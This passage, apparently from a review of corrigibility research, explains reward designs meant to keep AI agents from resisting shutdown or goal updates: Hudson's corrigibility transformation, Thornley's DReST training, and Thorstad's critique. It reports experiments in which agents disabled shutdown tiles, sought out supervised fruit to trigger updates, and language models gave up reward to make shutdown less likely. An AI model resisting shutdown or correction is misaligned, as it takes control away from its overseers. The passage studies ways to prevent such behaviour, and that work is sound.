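Because the agent can reject updates without penalty, unplugging the switch would lose it 2 in reward and gain it nothing. The bonus then makes accepting updates better than rejecting them. The agent gets the bonus whether or not anyone makes a request, so it has no reason to provoke one.

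Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible whenever the original reward doesn't depend on which goal the agent has. Hudson also proves that, until the first update request, an agent with the new goal does as well by the original goal as an agent that pursues the original directly. This second result requires that the agent's goal affect the world only through its actions, apart from some chance that the goal stays unchanged. The condition would fail if, for example, people treated an agent differently because they knew its goal.

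The new reward depends only on the current state and action, so it is a simple reward. Hudson adds a choice to the action instead of adding a record to the state. The payments depend on the transition probabilities, so the designer or a learning algorithm has to estimate them again if the environment changes. Errors in these estimates don't remove the incentive to accept updates, because the same estimate applies to accepting and rejecting. The errors could still make an action that blocks requests look better than it is.

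The agent must also be able to reject requests reliably and without losing anything, or it may still gain by blocking them. If it loses nothing by blocking requests, the new goal doesn't discourage it from doing so, so Hudson advises designing the channels that carry them so that the agent loses something by disrupting them. Rewarding the agent after it chooses an action but before it carries it out removes the incentive to change its own beliefs or goal. An extended version covers new agents that the agent creates, but it requires a definition of what counts as creating one. An agent that accepts every update may still do permanent damage before anyone sends one.

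Hudson tested the method in two gridworlds. In the first, the agent had to cross two tiles to reach its goal, and each tile had a 90% chance of shutting it down. One tile represented an approved request and the other an improper one. The agent could press a button to disable either tile, and most versions could also refuse the approved request. Hudson trained each version 64 times. With both tiles active, the transformed agent accepted the approved shutdown in 89% of runs, close to the 90% in which a request would arrive. An ordinary agent did so in 6%, and an agent with a large reward for shutting down in 9%. An agent that could not refuse never accepted, and it disabled the approved tile in 62.5% of runs. This supports the idea that being able to refuse without penalty removes the agent's reason to interfere.

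In the second experiment, an agent earned reward for picking any fruit, but picking unripe fruit under supervision could trigger an update to a policy that picked only ripe fruit. The transformed agent accepted an update in 95–98% of test runs, compared with about 5% for the ordinary agent. An agent given a large reward for being updated accepted updates almost as often when fruit was plentiful, but the rate fell to 74% when fruit was scarce. This agent also passed over ripe fruit next to it to look for supervised fruit.

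The 2026 version of *Corrigibility Transformation*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, adds a proof that these goals perform optimally among corrigible goals. It also adds results for language models writing code. In those tests, the models received the goal in a prompt, so the results don't show whether training would instil it.

### Paying less for repeated run lengths

Another proposal uses a reward that depends on earlier runs. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) suggests training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent tries to do well whether a run is short or long, but doesn't prefer either length. Thornley proves that, under further conditions, it will never give anything up to make one length more likely than another.

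Suppose an agent can collect 2 coins if it shuts down early and 10 if it doesn't, and the two are equally likely. For one coin, it can reduce the chance of early shutdown to 10%. Paying raises the average from 6 coins to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.2, so an ordinary agent pays. Thornley's agent compares 1 coin with 2 if it shuts down early, and 9 with 10 if it doesn't. Paying is worse in both cases, so it doesn't pay to change the chance of shutdown.

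To train this behaviour, Thornley and colleagues use a reward they call DReST. The agent plays a series of short games in the same environment and can choose how long each one lasts. In game i, a coin of value c earns

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, N is how many times the agent has chosen this length, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect in a game of this length. Dividing by m makes the best short game worth as much as the best long one. The first factor reduces the reward for lengths the agent has chosen often.

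With two lengths, two games and λ = 0.5, a perfectly played first game earns 1. The second earns 0.71 if the agent repeats the length and 1.41 if it changes. This is a version of "alternate", and an agent that remembered its first choice would switch and earn 2.41 in total. But the designers make the games indistinguishable to the agent, so it must choose lengths with the same probabilities in both. If it chooses the long game with probability p, its two choices differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5. Choosing by a fair coin toss earns 2.06 on average, while always choosing the same length earns 1.71.

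Thornley and colleagues prove that whenever there is more than one game, every optimal policy chooses all lengths with equal probability and collects as much as possible in each. No simple reward on the state within a game could do this, because simple rewards can't require randomness. Dividing by m alone would make the lengths tie, so always choosing the long game would also be optimal. A rule against history-based rewards would therefore exclude this safety method. The method also depends on hiding the history from the agent, because an agent that could leave itself a note would alternate between lengths instead of choosing at random.

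In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the experiments to neural networks and language models. Their post of the same name reports that gridworld agents in new environments collected 74% of the coins available for their chosen length, 11–18% better than ordinary agents. The eight-billion-parameter language models chose among short and long options in written scenarios. A further test used gambles that were absent from their training, in which the models could give something up to make early shutdown less likely, as in the coin example.

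| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness of the choice of length (maximum 1) | 0.009 | 0.998 | 0.709 | 0.999 |
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Prompts where influencing shutdown was the likeliest choice | 59% | 0.6% | 53% | 0% |

The training only partly carried over to the new kind of choice. The models still sometimes gave something up to influence shutdown, which a fully neutral agent would never do. They also chose from a short list of labelled options, which is much easier than recognising such a choice during a long task.

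Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the method sacrifices too much performance. Suppose a short game offers 1 coin and a long one offers 100. An ordinary agent chooses the long game and gets 100. The neutral agent averages 50.5 but still gets the highest possible score for usefulness, because usefulness is scored separately for each length. Thorstad compares this to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail, they will be richer if they don't pay their taxes. That reasoning ignores how not paying affects the chance of jail.

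Thornley and colleagues deliberately define usefulness this way, because an agent that always wanted the most coins would prefer longer games and might resist shutdown. They found that the extra training needed was small. This doesn't answer Thorstad's objection, which concerns what the trained agent gives up. In the earlier gamble, a neutral agent collects 2.2 fewer coins on average. Whether neutrality is worth that loss depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without it, and Thorstad argues that existing theorems and experiments don't establish this for catastrophic cases. Hudson is concerned instead that an agent that treats the length of its run as given may base its choices on very unlikely lengths.

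### Writing a specification

The designer must first decide what the state records. An instruction such as "open the door until someone asks you to stop" needs a state that shows whether someone has asked. Thorstad makes a related point about shutdown, using the example of a dog that prefers to eat something it finds on a walk but prefers to drop it when told to. An agent can likewise value the same action differently after a request.

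Even if the state includes the request, the robot may have an incentive to stop people from making it. The designer therefore has to check whether the robot can interfere with those people, as well as what it does after they ask.

A specification should also state which standard of equivalence a replacement must meet. Having the same optimal policies is not enough for a partly trained robot, as with the light penalty. For a switched reward, even positive scaling and potential shaping are safe only if the designer applies them to the whole reward, because rescaling one part can give the agent a reason to cause or prevent the event.

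Tests need to include the event and easy ways of influencing it, because training without them doesn't determine the reward in those situations. Thorstad discusses an argument by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár that starts from this gap. They take a learned reward that favours shutdown in a new situation, and swap the rewards for being shut down and for some state the agent can keep returning to. If training included neither state, both versions fit it equally well, but the second makes shutdown a mistake when the agent discounts the future only slightly. If all rewards that fit the training are equally likely, and there are many such states to swap with, the agent will probably avoid shutdown.

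Thorstad rejects the assumption that they are equally likely, because trained systems carry over what they have learned to similar cases. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. Cullen and colleagues' results suggest that this is partly right, but that a model can also carry over the wrong lesson. In their control tests, Qwen was willing to influence shutdown when doing so improved its results at every run length, as the theory predicts. Llama remained reluctant, so it had apparently learned to leave shutdown alone, rather than just to avoid sacrificing results to change it. The main test couldn't reveal this difference, because leaving shutdown alone was always the right answer in that test.
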